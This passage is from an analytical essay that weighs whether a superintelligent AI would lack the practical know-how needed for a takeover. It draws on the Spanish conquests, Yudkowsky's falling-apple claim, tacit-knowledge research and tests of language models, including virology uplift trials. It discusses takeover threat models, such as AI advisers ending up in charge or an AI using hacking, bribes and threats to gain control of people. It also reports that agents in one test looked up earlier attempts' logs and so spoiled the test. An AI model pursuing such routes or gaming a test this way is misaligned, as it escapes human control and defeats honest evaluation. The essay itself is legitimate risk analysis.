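Matthew Barnett, in a long comment on Kokotajlo's essay, thought it had missed the main cause of the conquests, which was disease. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases that killed a huge share of the people of the Americas, by some estimates 90% or more over time. Barnett pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans, like Europeans, had immunity to these diseases. He thought the conquests were better evidence of what a pandemic can do than of what a slightly superior force can do.

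Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that the Aztecs and Incas would have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over even if 90% of their people had died. Barnett answered that a society that loses so many people, including its commanders, is not just a smaller version of itself. Kokotajlo then qualified his conclusion that a small force can conquer large regions, adding "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long history books, he withdrew this caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct.

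He should probably have kept the caveat. One of his arguments was that Cortés had got very far before smallpox reached the Aztecs. That is impressive if Cortés had already ruled the empire for months. If Townsend is right, Cortés had by then formed an alliance, stayed a long time as a guest, and briefly held the emperor in irons before a disastrous retreat. Smallpox also killed many of his allies, so it does not fully explain his victory, but he won only after it had struck. In Peru, an epidemic set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Albuquerque succeeded without the help of an epidemic, but he was taking ports from the sea and did not try to rule the inland empires.

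The more the conquerors' success depended on their immunity to disease, the less it shows about whether reasoning ability can replace practical knowledge, because immunity is neither.

### Whose conquest was it?

Many historians now reject the idea that a few Spaniards overcame millions. Matthew Restall calls this a myth in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, where he argues, according to the Publishers Weekly review, that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives". In a review of Restall's book and seven others, Dyck notes that local leaders often started the alliances for their own purposes. On this view, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés to destroy an old enemy, and he should not get the credit for a war that they largely fought.

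Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or lost without allies, but thinks Spanish technology kept the allies loyal. During the siege, the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, and many allies went home. By Cortés's account, the allies came back after a ship arrived at Veracruz with powder and crossbows. People deciding which side to join could see that the Spaniards would keep getting supplies from overseas.

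Kokotajlo responds by making the allies part of his theory. "Military takeover is a diplomatic process", he said in his talk. A small force wins a fight, gains allies, and uses them to win a bigger fight, so it never has to be stronger than everyone at once. He suggests that an AI takeover could likewise be a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

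This answers the objection about numbers well, but accepting it means giving up most of the claim about knowledge. Although Cortés had little local knowledge when he landed, the army that took Tenochtitlan had a great deal. The allies also did not simply hand over power. Carballo explains that the Tlaxcalans expected Spanish rule to be milder than it was, because they were used to empires that took tribute and left local government alone. Even so, Tlaxcala bargained for partial self-government and kept it for the rest of the century.

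### Experience is know-how too

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors judged people well because they had done this kind of thing before, which makes them a poor example of pure reasoning. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for generations. The Spaniards had practised on the Canary Islands and in the Caribbean, and taking a king hostage was an old European tactic. Pizarro's plan resembled Cortés's, and he presumably copied it.

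According to an ICT article on Restall's work, the conquistadors were "freebooting tradesmen" rather than royal soldiers, and many could barely read. They gained this experience outside military academies, by taking part in one another's expeditions and talking about them, much as the Hadza learn to make bows. Steel, gunpowder and ships that could cross an ocean were also products of cumulative culture. So although the Spaniards lacked the Aztecs' know-how, they had plenty of their own that was very well suited to conquest.

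Kokotajlo acknowledges that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, "but perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". The conquests cannot support this suggestion, because nobody thinks the Spaniards reasoned better than the Aztecs by anything like the margin that separates a superintelligence from a human. An AI could read about Cortés, and Pizarro did benefit from such stories, but he also had years of practice.

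### Narváez in Florida

Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had beaten on the coast, led his own expedition from Spain on 17 June 1527, six years after Tenochtitlan fell. He had a royal commission to conquer and govern Florida, a name that then covered a vast and mostly unknown territory. His treasurer, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, wrote in *La Relación* that the expedition set out with five ships and about 600 men. More than 140 men deserted at Santo Domingo, and a hurricane destroyed two ships off Cuba. In 1528 Narváez marched inland in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four came back.

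Narváez had sent his ships on along the coast and never found them again. His men struggled through swamps under attack and found no rich empire. They built makeshift boats to escape, and Narváez vanished in one of them. In November the remaining boats were wrecked on the Texas coast. Cabeza de Vaca and three others walked to Mexico, arriving about eight years after the landing.

| | Cortés, 1519 | Narváez, 1528 |
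|---|---|---|
| Men at the start | About 500 | About 300 |
| Interpreters for the local language | Two, working in relay | None |
| Contact with ships | A garrison at Veracruz, ten supply ships | Lost soon after landing |
| Empire within reach | Aztec empire, with many discontented subjects | None |
| Indigenous allies at the end | 80,000 to 200,000 | None |

Narváez came from the same culture as Cortés, had the same kinds of weapons, had long experience in the Caribbean, and had seen first-hand how Cortés operated. Inherited know-how about conquest was therefore not enough.

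Poor judgement was part of the reason. Cyclone Covey, in the preface to his translation of Cabeza de Vaca's *Adventures in the Unknown Interior of America*, calls Narváez a "grasping bungler" and blames the disaster on his decision to leave the ships, which Cabeza de Vaca had opposed. Covey relies heavily on Cabeza de Vaca, who had reason to present himself as having been right. But marching into unknown country without a secure supply line was an obvious risk, and a better reasoner could have avoided it without knowing anything about Florida. Cortés destroyed his own ships, but only after he had set up a port where others could find him.

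Better judgement would probably have saved most of the men, but it is much less likely to have won them a kingdom. Covey notes that several later expeditions to the region, including Hernando de Soto's, suffered in much the same way. In Mexico and Peru, an invader could seize a capital, a ruler and a system that already delivered food and labour. Narváez had no such state to capture, so his men had to find their own food in country they did not know, as Burke's party did at Cooper Creek.

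Failures like his also change the odds. Kokotajlo wrote in his essay that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". When asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar, and he added that this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. Anyone estimating a small force's chances in advance has to count these parties, even though they never found an empire to conquer, because they set out without knowing whether they would find one.

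The four survivors lived by making themselves useful. Cabeza de Vaca spent years as a travelling merchant among the peoples of the Texas coast and interior. Later all four worked as healers, and people heard of them before they arrived. In one town people gave them more than 600 deer hearts. With no army and hardly any equipment, they had more influence over the people around them than Narváez ever did. Gaining that influence took years of living with those people and adopting their ways, and the survivors used it to get home.

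### Power over people and premise 2

Premise 2, that whatever explains human power is also what an AI would need to overpower humans, is false in its simplest form. The Aztecs could feed a city of 200,000 because they knew how to grow maize on artificial islands in a lake, and Cortés never had to learn how. He needed people who would feed him, guide him and fight for him, and enough understanding of their quarrels to get them to do it. That was far less to learn than the contents of a manual for Inuit technology, which Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think would fill hundreds of pages. It was also easier to learn, because people could tell him.

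A weaker form of the premise still holds. Cortés could borrow the Tlaxcalans' know-how because he had something to offer them and something to threaten them with, and both came from know-how that Europeans had inherited. An AI that hoped to work through people would also need something they wanted or feared. This would not have to come from European know-how or from force, as the four healers found. But Narváez, who had soldiers, horses and guns, could not feed his men when he failed to get the people of Florida to help him.

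## The falling apple: how much can be inferred without experiment

Cortés learned what he needed about Mexico by asking people who lived there. An AI with nobody to ask and no chance to experiment would have to rely on inference from what it had already observed. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known claim about how much can be inferred this way in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars start to flicker, one each second, timed so that only observers on Earth see a regular signal. In a month and a half they send 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. Scientists study it for years and develop two rival theories. Ten years later, a second grid supports the theory that the grids are flat pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. The next grid shows how the objects accelerate, and after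 a few more, the pictures look just as the scientists expect. The senders turn out to be rather dim beings who are apparently running humanity as a computer simulation. Humans study their psychology, persuade them to give access to their internet, and gain power over them within three of the senders' days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky wants readers to imagine an AI in the humans' position. He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of what he could observe.

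### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would perhaps rank below Newton's, but it would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". If the superintelligence also saw a bent blade of grass, it might guess the theory from a single frame.

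Holding a hypothesis is much weaker than confirming it. Yudkowsky's superintelligence is Bayesian, meaning that it gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. For two rival theories the rule is:

new odds of Einstein against Newton = old odds × (probability of the frames if Einstein is right ÷ probability of the frames if Newton is right)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds do not change, so the frames cannot help the AI choose between the two. The frames can still make both theories more likely by eliminating other ideas, such as that apples hang in the air.

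Yudkowsky accepts two limits on what can be learned from data. The first is that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits can at best single out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. He is right that the amount of data is not the obstacle, because an uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains more than seven million bits, far more than anyone needs to write down the known laws of physics. The second limit, which matters much more for the apple, is that a bit provides no information about a quantity it has no connection with.

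His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could calculate, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights with each new piece of data. It would take infinite computing power. A perfect reasoner by this standard would have general relativity among its hypotheses before it saw any apple, so the weak claim is true almost by definition. The important question is how far the frames would raise the theory's ranking.

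### Three positions and a tiny correction

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first one. It has fallen 5.45 millimetres by the second frame and 21.8 millimetres by the third. An object with constant acceleration *a* follows the equation

y = y₀ + v₀t + ½at²

This has three unknowns: the starting position, the starting speed and the acceleration. Three positions are exactly enough to calculate them. If Δt is the time between frames, the acceleration is

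a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

which here gives 9.8 metres per second squared, the correct value. But if the apple had been at 30 millimetres in the third frame, the formula would have given 17.2, and the curve would have passed through all three points just as perfectly. Three frames can therefore show that the apple's speed is changing, but they cannot test whether its acceleration is constant. That takes a fourth frame, in which the apple should have fallen 49 millimetres.

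More frames would soon make constant acceleration very likely, but they would not be evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes the acceleration by a fraction of order GM/(rc²), or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, the difference is 0.7 nanometres. In a picture 1,000 pixels high that shows one metre, each pixel covers a millimetre, which is more than a million times that difference.

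Even a perfect camera would not solve the problem, because the AI has to work out the strength of gravity from the same fall. It would record a very slightly higher acceleration and have nothing to compare it with.

### titotal's investigation

In a 2023 post, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined a strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim. On this reading, three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the AI's list of hypotheses, and one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal admits that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the AI would write down the equations, but argues that this would not count as deducing them.

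titotal grants that a few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the AI could notice that marks near its centre had moved further than marks near its edge, while some had disappeared on one side and others had appeared on the opposite side. It could conclude that it was looking at a solid object in three dimensions. After that each frame would add less, and frame 2,001 would add hardly anything to the first 2,000.

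In Newton's theory of gravity, all masses attract one another, but falling apples give no sign of this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is smaller because of an arithmetic slip that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. The video would show two apples falling without visibly approaching each other, and for a viewer who had never heard of the Earth, this would count against Newton. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

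The AI would also have simpler explanations than Newton's, such as the ground pulling everything down at the same rate or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Even if the AI guessed that such an object existed, it could not check that the force weakens with the square of the distance, because lifting an apple by a metre reduces the Earth's pull by only 3 parts in 10 million. Grass wouldn't help either, because a stiff, heavy blade can bend as far as a soft, light one.

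The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's weaker claim. Einstein started from the idea that a falling object behaves the same way in an accelerating laboratory as under gravity, and a superintelligence might well reach general relativity the same way. But it could not learn from the apple whether the theory was true. Physicists were persuaded by telescope observations, which showed that Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and that starlight grazing the sun bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

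titotal had also played a trick on readers. The post opened with pictures of an apple and a field of grass and invited them to think about how an AI could deduce relativity from them. Both pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

### Is Einstein's theory simpler than Newton's?

One commenter objected that titotal's post treated Newton's theory as the default. The commenter argued that the formula for the force between two masses fits both Newton's theory and Einstein's, and that Einstein's equations might be simpler to a mind as comfortable with curved geometry as people are with flat. titotal replied that anyone programming a falling apple would leave out both theories and give it a constant downward force. The commenter answered that this confuses laws that are easy to compute with laws that are simple to state. titotal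 then conceded that general relativity might be the simpler explanation for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for someone who had seen only three pictures. The commenter was not defending the three-frame claim, which they called irrelevant to anything they cared about.

Another commenter argued that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on chemistry and so on the rest of modern physics. An AI could look for simple laws that give rise to living things and find ours among them. In principle this is the best argument for Yudkowsky, but the search would mean simulating whole universes until one of them produced apples. A third commenter pointed out that to predict the pixels, the AI must also infer that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and describing all that takes far more information than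 describing gravity. Messier laws that led to the picture more directly might take less information overall.

Yudkowsky's weak claim is therefore defensible for a reasoner with practically unlimited computing power, and titotal is right about the strong one. The strong claim matters more for an AI trying to get something done, because a long list of possible worlds that includes the real one is not much use to an engineer who has to build something that works.

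### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more realistic test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could "independently derive" something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider an AI that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

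Such a model would start with far more evidence than a falling apple. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea about accelerating laboratories, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for half a century. When Einstein finished his theory, he could test it against Mercury's orbit without waiting for a new experiment. This is good evidence that reasoning can sometimes produce a major discovery from existing records. An AI trained on today's scientific literature might find other unexplained anomalies in it.

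Researchers have built models of roughly the kind Hassabis would need. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on historical text with a 1913 cutoff. They used a set of 2,344 historical events to test whether the model kept to that cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They cite Hassabis's question as a reason to build such models, though their model's cutoff is 15 years too late to answer it.

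Both models are small, and a failure by either would be weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could do. Levine and colleagues gave their historical models examples of computer programs and asked them to write new ones. The models' only correct answers were one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, a model changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

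A success would be hard to trust for a different reason, which is that the answer might be in the training data. Modern text got into talkie's training data, so an earlier version learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the current one learned some details of the Second World War. A few pages about curved spacetime could likewise invalidate Hassabis's test. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, had a similar problem when it asked AI agents to discover the rules of simulated worlds by experiment. When old logs were visible, the agents sometimes tried to look up previous attempts instead. Looking up earlier results invalidates a test, but it is a sensible way for an AI to get knowledge it lacks.

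Programs much weaker than today's could find physical laws when the data showed them clearly. BBC Science Focus describes a 2009 Cornell University program that recovered Newton's second law of motion from measurements of a swinging pendulum. The article explains that a program would need data on objects behaving according to special relativity to find E=mc².

### Proofs, calculations and drug trials

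Mathematics requires no such observation, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from such checks, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. An AI working on such problems can try an idea, learn that it fails and try another, all inside a data centre.

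Calculation can also reveal a lot in physics when the theory is known and the measurements already exist. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory and old observations of Uranus, which had strayed from its predicted path, to work out where an unseen planet must be. Johann Galle searched there with a telescope and found Neptune on the first night, within one degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, closer to the sun, to explain Mercury's odd orbit, but astronomers searched for decades and never found it. Each planet would have accounted for the records he had, and only telescope observations could show whether it existed.

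Observing a drug's effects takes years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find rentosertib, a possible treatment for scarring of the lungs, but the company still has to give the drug to patients and follow them to learn how well it works. A better reasoner could choose a more promising drug or design a more efficient trial. It would still have to wait a year to learn how patients' lungs are after a year of treatment, unless it had a model of the human body accurate enough to replace the trial.

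### Fukuyama and Sotala on trial and error

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that no intelligence could have such a model, even of ordinary products. Designers try an idea, fail and change the design, and he thinks "no amount of superintelligence" will simulate material objects well enough to replace this trial and error.

Taken literally, he is claiming too much. Engineers already avoid building many prototypes by simulating car crashes, and the wheel that students in Lille adjusted by trial and error was simple enough to calculate. But a simulation's accuracy depends on measurements of the materials, and manufacturers still crash real cars. Better reasoning should reduce the number of trials, sometimes to one or two, but it is unlikely to eliminate them for a complicated new device.

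Fukuyama also describes cities in poor countries that lack clean water although engineers know how to supply it. Residents don't want to pay more, water workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. He says a superintelligence might understand all this and still have no way to overcome it. The obstacle in this example is a lack of power rather than knowledge. Fukuyama is writing about economic growth, though, and an AI trying to take over could try bribes and threats that a water engineer would not consider.

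Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, agrees that nobody becomes an expert without feedback. Weather forecasters become experts because they face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out. But some people learn much more than others from the same experience, and Sotala sees no reason why human brains, limited by things like the size of the birth canal, should be close to the maximum that can be learned from it.

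He also argues that feedback does not have to come from acting in the world. Chess players improve by guessing each move in a grandmaster's game, looking it up, and working out what they missed when they are wrong. This is tiring, so people can do it only for limited periods, but an AI with enough computing power could do it with everything it observed. It could also read half of an online argument, predict the rest and check. In this way it might learn a great deal about people without talking to anyone.

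Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that reasoning can make up for a lack of inside information. The best amateurs, called superforecasters, predicted political events more accurately than professional analysts with access to classified data. They predicted events 300 days ahead better than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects, though they could look things up. But the questions were mostly about the next year or so, and Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who think long-term political forecasts are practically worthless even when experts make them.

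An AI also cannot use recorded behaviour to check its predictions about situations that never occurred. It can test a prediction of how a general answered a real letter by reading his answer, but there is no answer to read for a letter that nobody wrote. A takeover plan would depend on how people respond to something new that the AI does. The record would make the AI's guesses about this better than a stranger's, but it would have to act to find out whether they were right.

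### Which gaps inference can fill

An AI can work out by reasoning anything that follows from what it already knows, however hard the derivation is. It can also find new explanations if the observations needed to choose between them are already on record, as they were for Mercury's orbit in 1915. In both cases it can check its own work. But reasoning cannot give it a measurement that nobody has made, or a local fact that can't be inferred from its data, such as which officer in a barracks has the keys. In those cases, reasoning can only help it make better guesses and choose quicker tests.

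Sotala accepts that physics would probably require new experiments, but thinks an AI might not need physics. It could concentrate on fields it could master from existing material, such as mathematics and software security, and perhaps get enough power from those. This is a serious possibility, because an attacker can practise on a private copy of the software, and testing an attack is almost as quick as checking a proof. These skills would be enough for a takeover only if the AI could use control of computers to gain control of people and factories.

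The humans in *That Alien Message* also need more than reasoning. Once they are on the senders' internet, they read a few of the senders' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the senders had. They also break into computers, but to build their first machines they have to pay someone to mix the contents of vials that arrive in the post.

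## Practical knowledge in text and in language models

Developers train language models on more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a model has far less to work out for itself than a mind that knew only a falling apple. Whether such a model lacks the know-how for a takeover, as premise 3 claims, depends partly on how much know-how people write down. They write some of it down late. For example, nobody had written about the danger of nardoo when Burke and Wills were eating it. People may never write down some of the rest, and scholars have argued since the 1940s about whether they could.

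### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Someone can memorise the maxims in chess strategy books and still play badly, while a good player may be unable to state any of them. Ryle rejected the idea that a skilled person first consults a rule in their head and then applies it, because choosing a suitable rule and applying it sensibly also take skill. If that skill required another rule, choosing that one would require yet another, and nobody would ever act.

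The philosopher Jason Stanley disagrees and treats know-how as a kind of knowledge of facts. In his view, someone who knows how to swim knows that a certain way of moving is a way for them to swim. Levy sides against Stanley in the note about learning culture from books.

Michael Polanyi popularized the idea of tacit knowledge, remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall turns the handlebars towards the fall, and for a given lean the sharpness of the turn has to vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a child who keeps falling off. But a machine that could measure its speed and lean a thousand times a second might use the rule directly. Some knowledge may therefore be tacit only because people react too slowly to follow the instructions.

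Language models can also learn more from text than the facts it states. Developers adjust a model's parameters until it predicts the next word well, and it ends up writing grammatical sentences without being given the rules of grammar. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, take this as a sign that patterns in text may be enough for learning many features of language. Most native speakers cannot explain their grammar either, so the model has learned a tacit skill from text. But writing is an unusually easy skill to learn this way, because every sentence is a finished example of it, whereas a recipe only describes how to bake a loaf.

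### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

The best-known evidence that written instructions can fail is a study of the TEA laser, which sends a very fast electrical discharge through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. A laboratory in Quebec announced the laser around 1970, and the sociologist Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the design as it spread to other laboratories. He found that no scientist managed to build one from published or other written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one, and contact with someone who had only heard how to do it was not enough.

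In an interview with Physics Today, Harry Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Scientists who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work.

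The wire's inductance, its tendency to oppose changes in current, was too high. The discharge time rises with the square root of the inductance, so making the wire four times as long roughly doubles the discharge time. The scientists in Collins's study surely knew the theory needed to calculate this, but a circuit diagram shows how the parts connect, not how long the wires are. A much better reasoner might have considered everything the diagram omitted and found the fault without a visit, especially since each attempt showed at once whether the laser fired.

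Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" put into formulae, diagrams or instructions. The difference between "cannot" and "have not" matters greatly for an AI. The length of the wire had not been written down, but one sentence would have conveyed it. The builders presumably left it out because they did not realise that others would do it differently. Now that it is in print, a language model can learn it like any other fact. The study is therefore good evidence that technical papers omit essential know-how, but only weak evidence that such know-how could never be written down.

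Some omissions take much longer to repair. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which is a measure of how slowly a crystal loses energy when it vibrates. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat them. Collins attributes part of the delay to a lack of tacit knowledge and also discusses trust. Scientists who fail to reproduce a result have to decide whether they lack a skill or the result is wrong. An AI that had only the published paper would have the same problem, and more reading might not solve it.

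In a later book, Collins distinguished knowledge that people merely leave unsaid from bodily skill and from what he calls collective tacit knowledge. According to Keith Taber's review, Collins locates collective tacit knowledge in society and sees individuals as parasites on it. Balancing on a bicycle is a bodily skill, but riding through city traffic also requires a sense of what local drivers expect. Those expectations change, so a rider needs continued contact with other road users to keep up.

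Yet Collins also argued that people can learn to talk fluently about a practice without being able to do it, an ability he calls interactional expertise. He tested this idea on himself after decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, though he could not have built or run a detector. He and one of the physicists answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field compared their answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which of the two was the physicist, and two thought Collins was.

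Like Collins in this test, a language model can discuss a practice it has never carried out. But Collins learned through years of conversation with physicists, and he did not think reading their papers would have been enough. Models also learn from a great deal of informal writing, which is closer to conversation than to journal articles.

### What text holds without stating it

Papers and textbooks describe how things should go, while repair manuals list what usually goes wrong and accident reports reconstruct particular failures. In internet forums, people describe problems they have not yet solved, and a video transcript may include a mechanic's remark that a certain bolt always sticks. A model trained to predict the next reply in thousands of forum discussions will do better if it learns which symptoms go with which faults, even where nobody has stated the connection as a rule. It may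 also learn which step beginners tend to forget, something an expert writing a manual easily overlooks.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could extract unstated know-how in this way. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 written exchanges between maths tutors and primary-school pupils. Each exchange ended in a pupil's mistake and came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The researchers asked the model to describe how the experts think, then compared its guidance with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

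People who had never taught maths then read one of these guides, or none, and replied to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, those without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those with the interview framework scored 0.43 below. Those with the guide from the transcripts did about as well as the experts. The experts apparently showed something in their replies that they had not explained clearly in the interviews.

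The difference was mainly in tone. Tutors using the guide from the transcripts were supposed to acknowledge the pupil's effort first and end with encouragement, whereas the framework listed encouragement as one option among many. The novices who used the guide wrote more caring replies than those who used the framework, but not significantly more useful ones. GPT-4o also did the scoring, which may have favoured advice from the same model. Tutoring by text message also leaves an unusually complete record, because tutors act only by writing, whereas years of messages between seal hunters would not record how the hunters stood at a breathing hole.

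### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. If models mostly pass on what people have written, this comparison may fit them better than the idea that they are newcomers with minds of their own. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know about a product, so a shopper does not have to know it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Such summaries always lose detail, and Farrell and colleagues expect models to be least accurate where the training data contain few examples or the situation is entirely new.

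This view counts against premise 3, because it treats a model as a distillation of cumulative culture. But it also gives a reason not to fear a takeover by the model, because it likens the model to a library, which does not seize power. Farrell and colleagues say that large models, unlike people, cannot act on a changing world, revise their beliefs in response or set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system might one day do these things, but deny that making current designs larger will produce one. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

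The comparison with a library fits a model that has learned only to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and gets a reward if it succeeds. *Training AI will take longer than you think* (David Hugh-Jones, Wyclif's Dust, 2025) illustrates the difference with "2 + 2". Training on text rewards the answer "4" because many people have written it down, while reinforcement learning rewards it because it is correct. Reinforcement learning therefore gives a model some feedback on what works, at least where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof in Lean. A model that produces a new proof has done more than retrieve existing text.

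### Imitation and innovation since 2023

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tried to measure the gap between passing on knowledge and adding to it. They asked people and models to solve everyday problems without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. For the circle, the choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but would not help; a round-bottomed teapot, which would help; and a stove. In a separate task, they asked which object went best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

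| | Picked the object that goes with the tool | Picked the object that solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this sort of innovation, but their own results are a reason to treat that conclusion with caution. The oldest model strongly favored the wrong object, scoring well below the one-third expected from random choice, while GPT-4 came within ten points of the children. Scores improved so much between models that any single model's score was a poor guide to what training on text could achieve.

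Samiei, Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues later tested discovery in a different way in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026). They gave people and models four objects and a machine that only some of the objects could switch on. In half the trials any one of the working objects was enough, and in the other half all of them had to be used at once. The 16 possible sets of objects and two possible rules gave 32 hypotheses. Participants chose which combinations to try and when to stop. Under the harder rule, which required all the working objects, 34 of 51 adults identified both the rule and the objects, while GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 trials. Other models did much worse, and one succeeded only once.

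A model from 2025 could match or beat ordinary adults at finding an unfamiliar rule by experiment, at least in a world with four objects. Under the harder rule, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful trials, and successful adults averaged 11.2. Samiei and colleagues point out that the best people searched more efficiently than any model. These were six top performers, selected for their perfect answers, who averaged 8.5 tests.

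In the same study, adults who ran their own tests under the harder rule identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for those who only watched someone else's tests. This is some evidence that people learn less from reading scientific text, which mostly records other people's tests, than from running tests themselves. The models did not consistently do better when they chose their own tests, so this disadvantage may not apply to them in the same way.

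Language models still struggle to use familiar objects in new ways. *CreativityBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on problems that required unusual uses of available objects. The models could often pick a plausible object but failed to identify the right part of it or the physical mechanism that would solve the problem. Increasing model size soon stopped helping much, and asking the models to reason step by step helped little. People rarely write down which edge of an object is stiff enough to pry with, because anyone who picks it up can tell.

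### Virology questions and laboratory work

Biologists have compared what models can say with what people can do with the models' help. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 has 322 questions, many with images, about why laboratory work has gone wrong. Dozens of expert virologists helped write it, aiming to include the tacit knowledge that people pick up in the lab. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties, with internet access, got about 22% right, while OpenAI's o3 got about 44%. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, o3 outscored 94% of the experts.

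A model could hardly get such a score if none of what virologists learn in the lab were written down. Still, o3 got more than half the questions wrong, and the test measured only its ability to answer questions.

The research group Active Site then ran a trial to test whether such answers help beginners in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks with no instruction except safety training. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Staff judged the results without knowing which group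 each sample came from.

| | Internet and models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for completing the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

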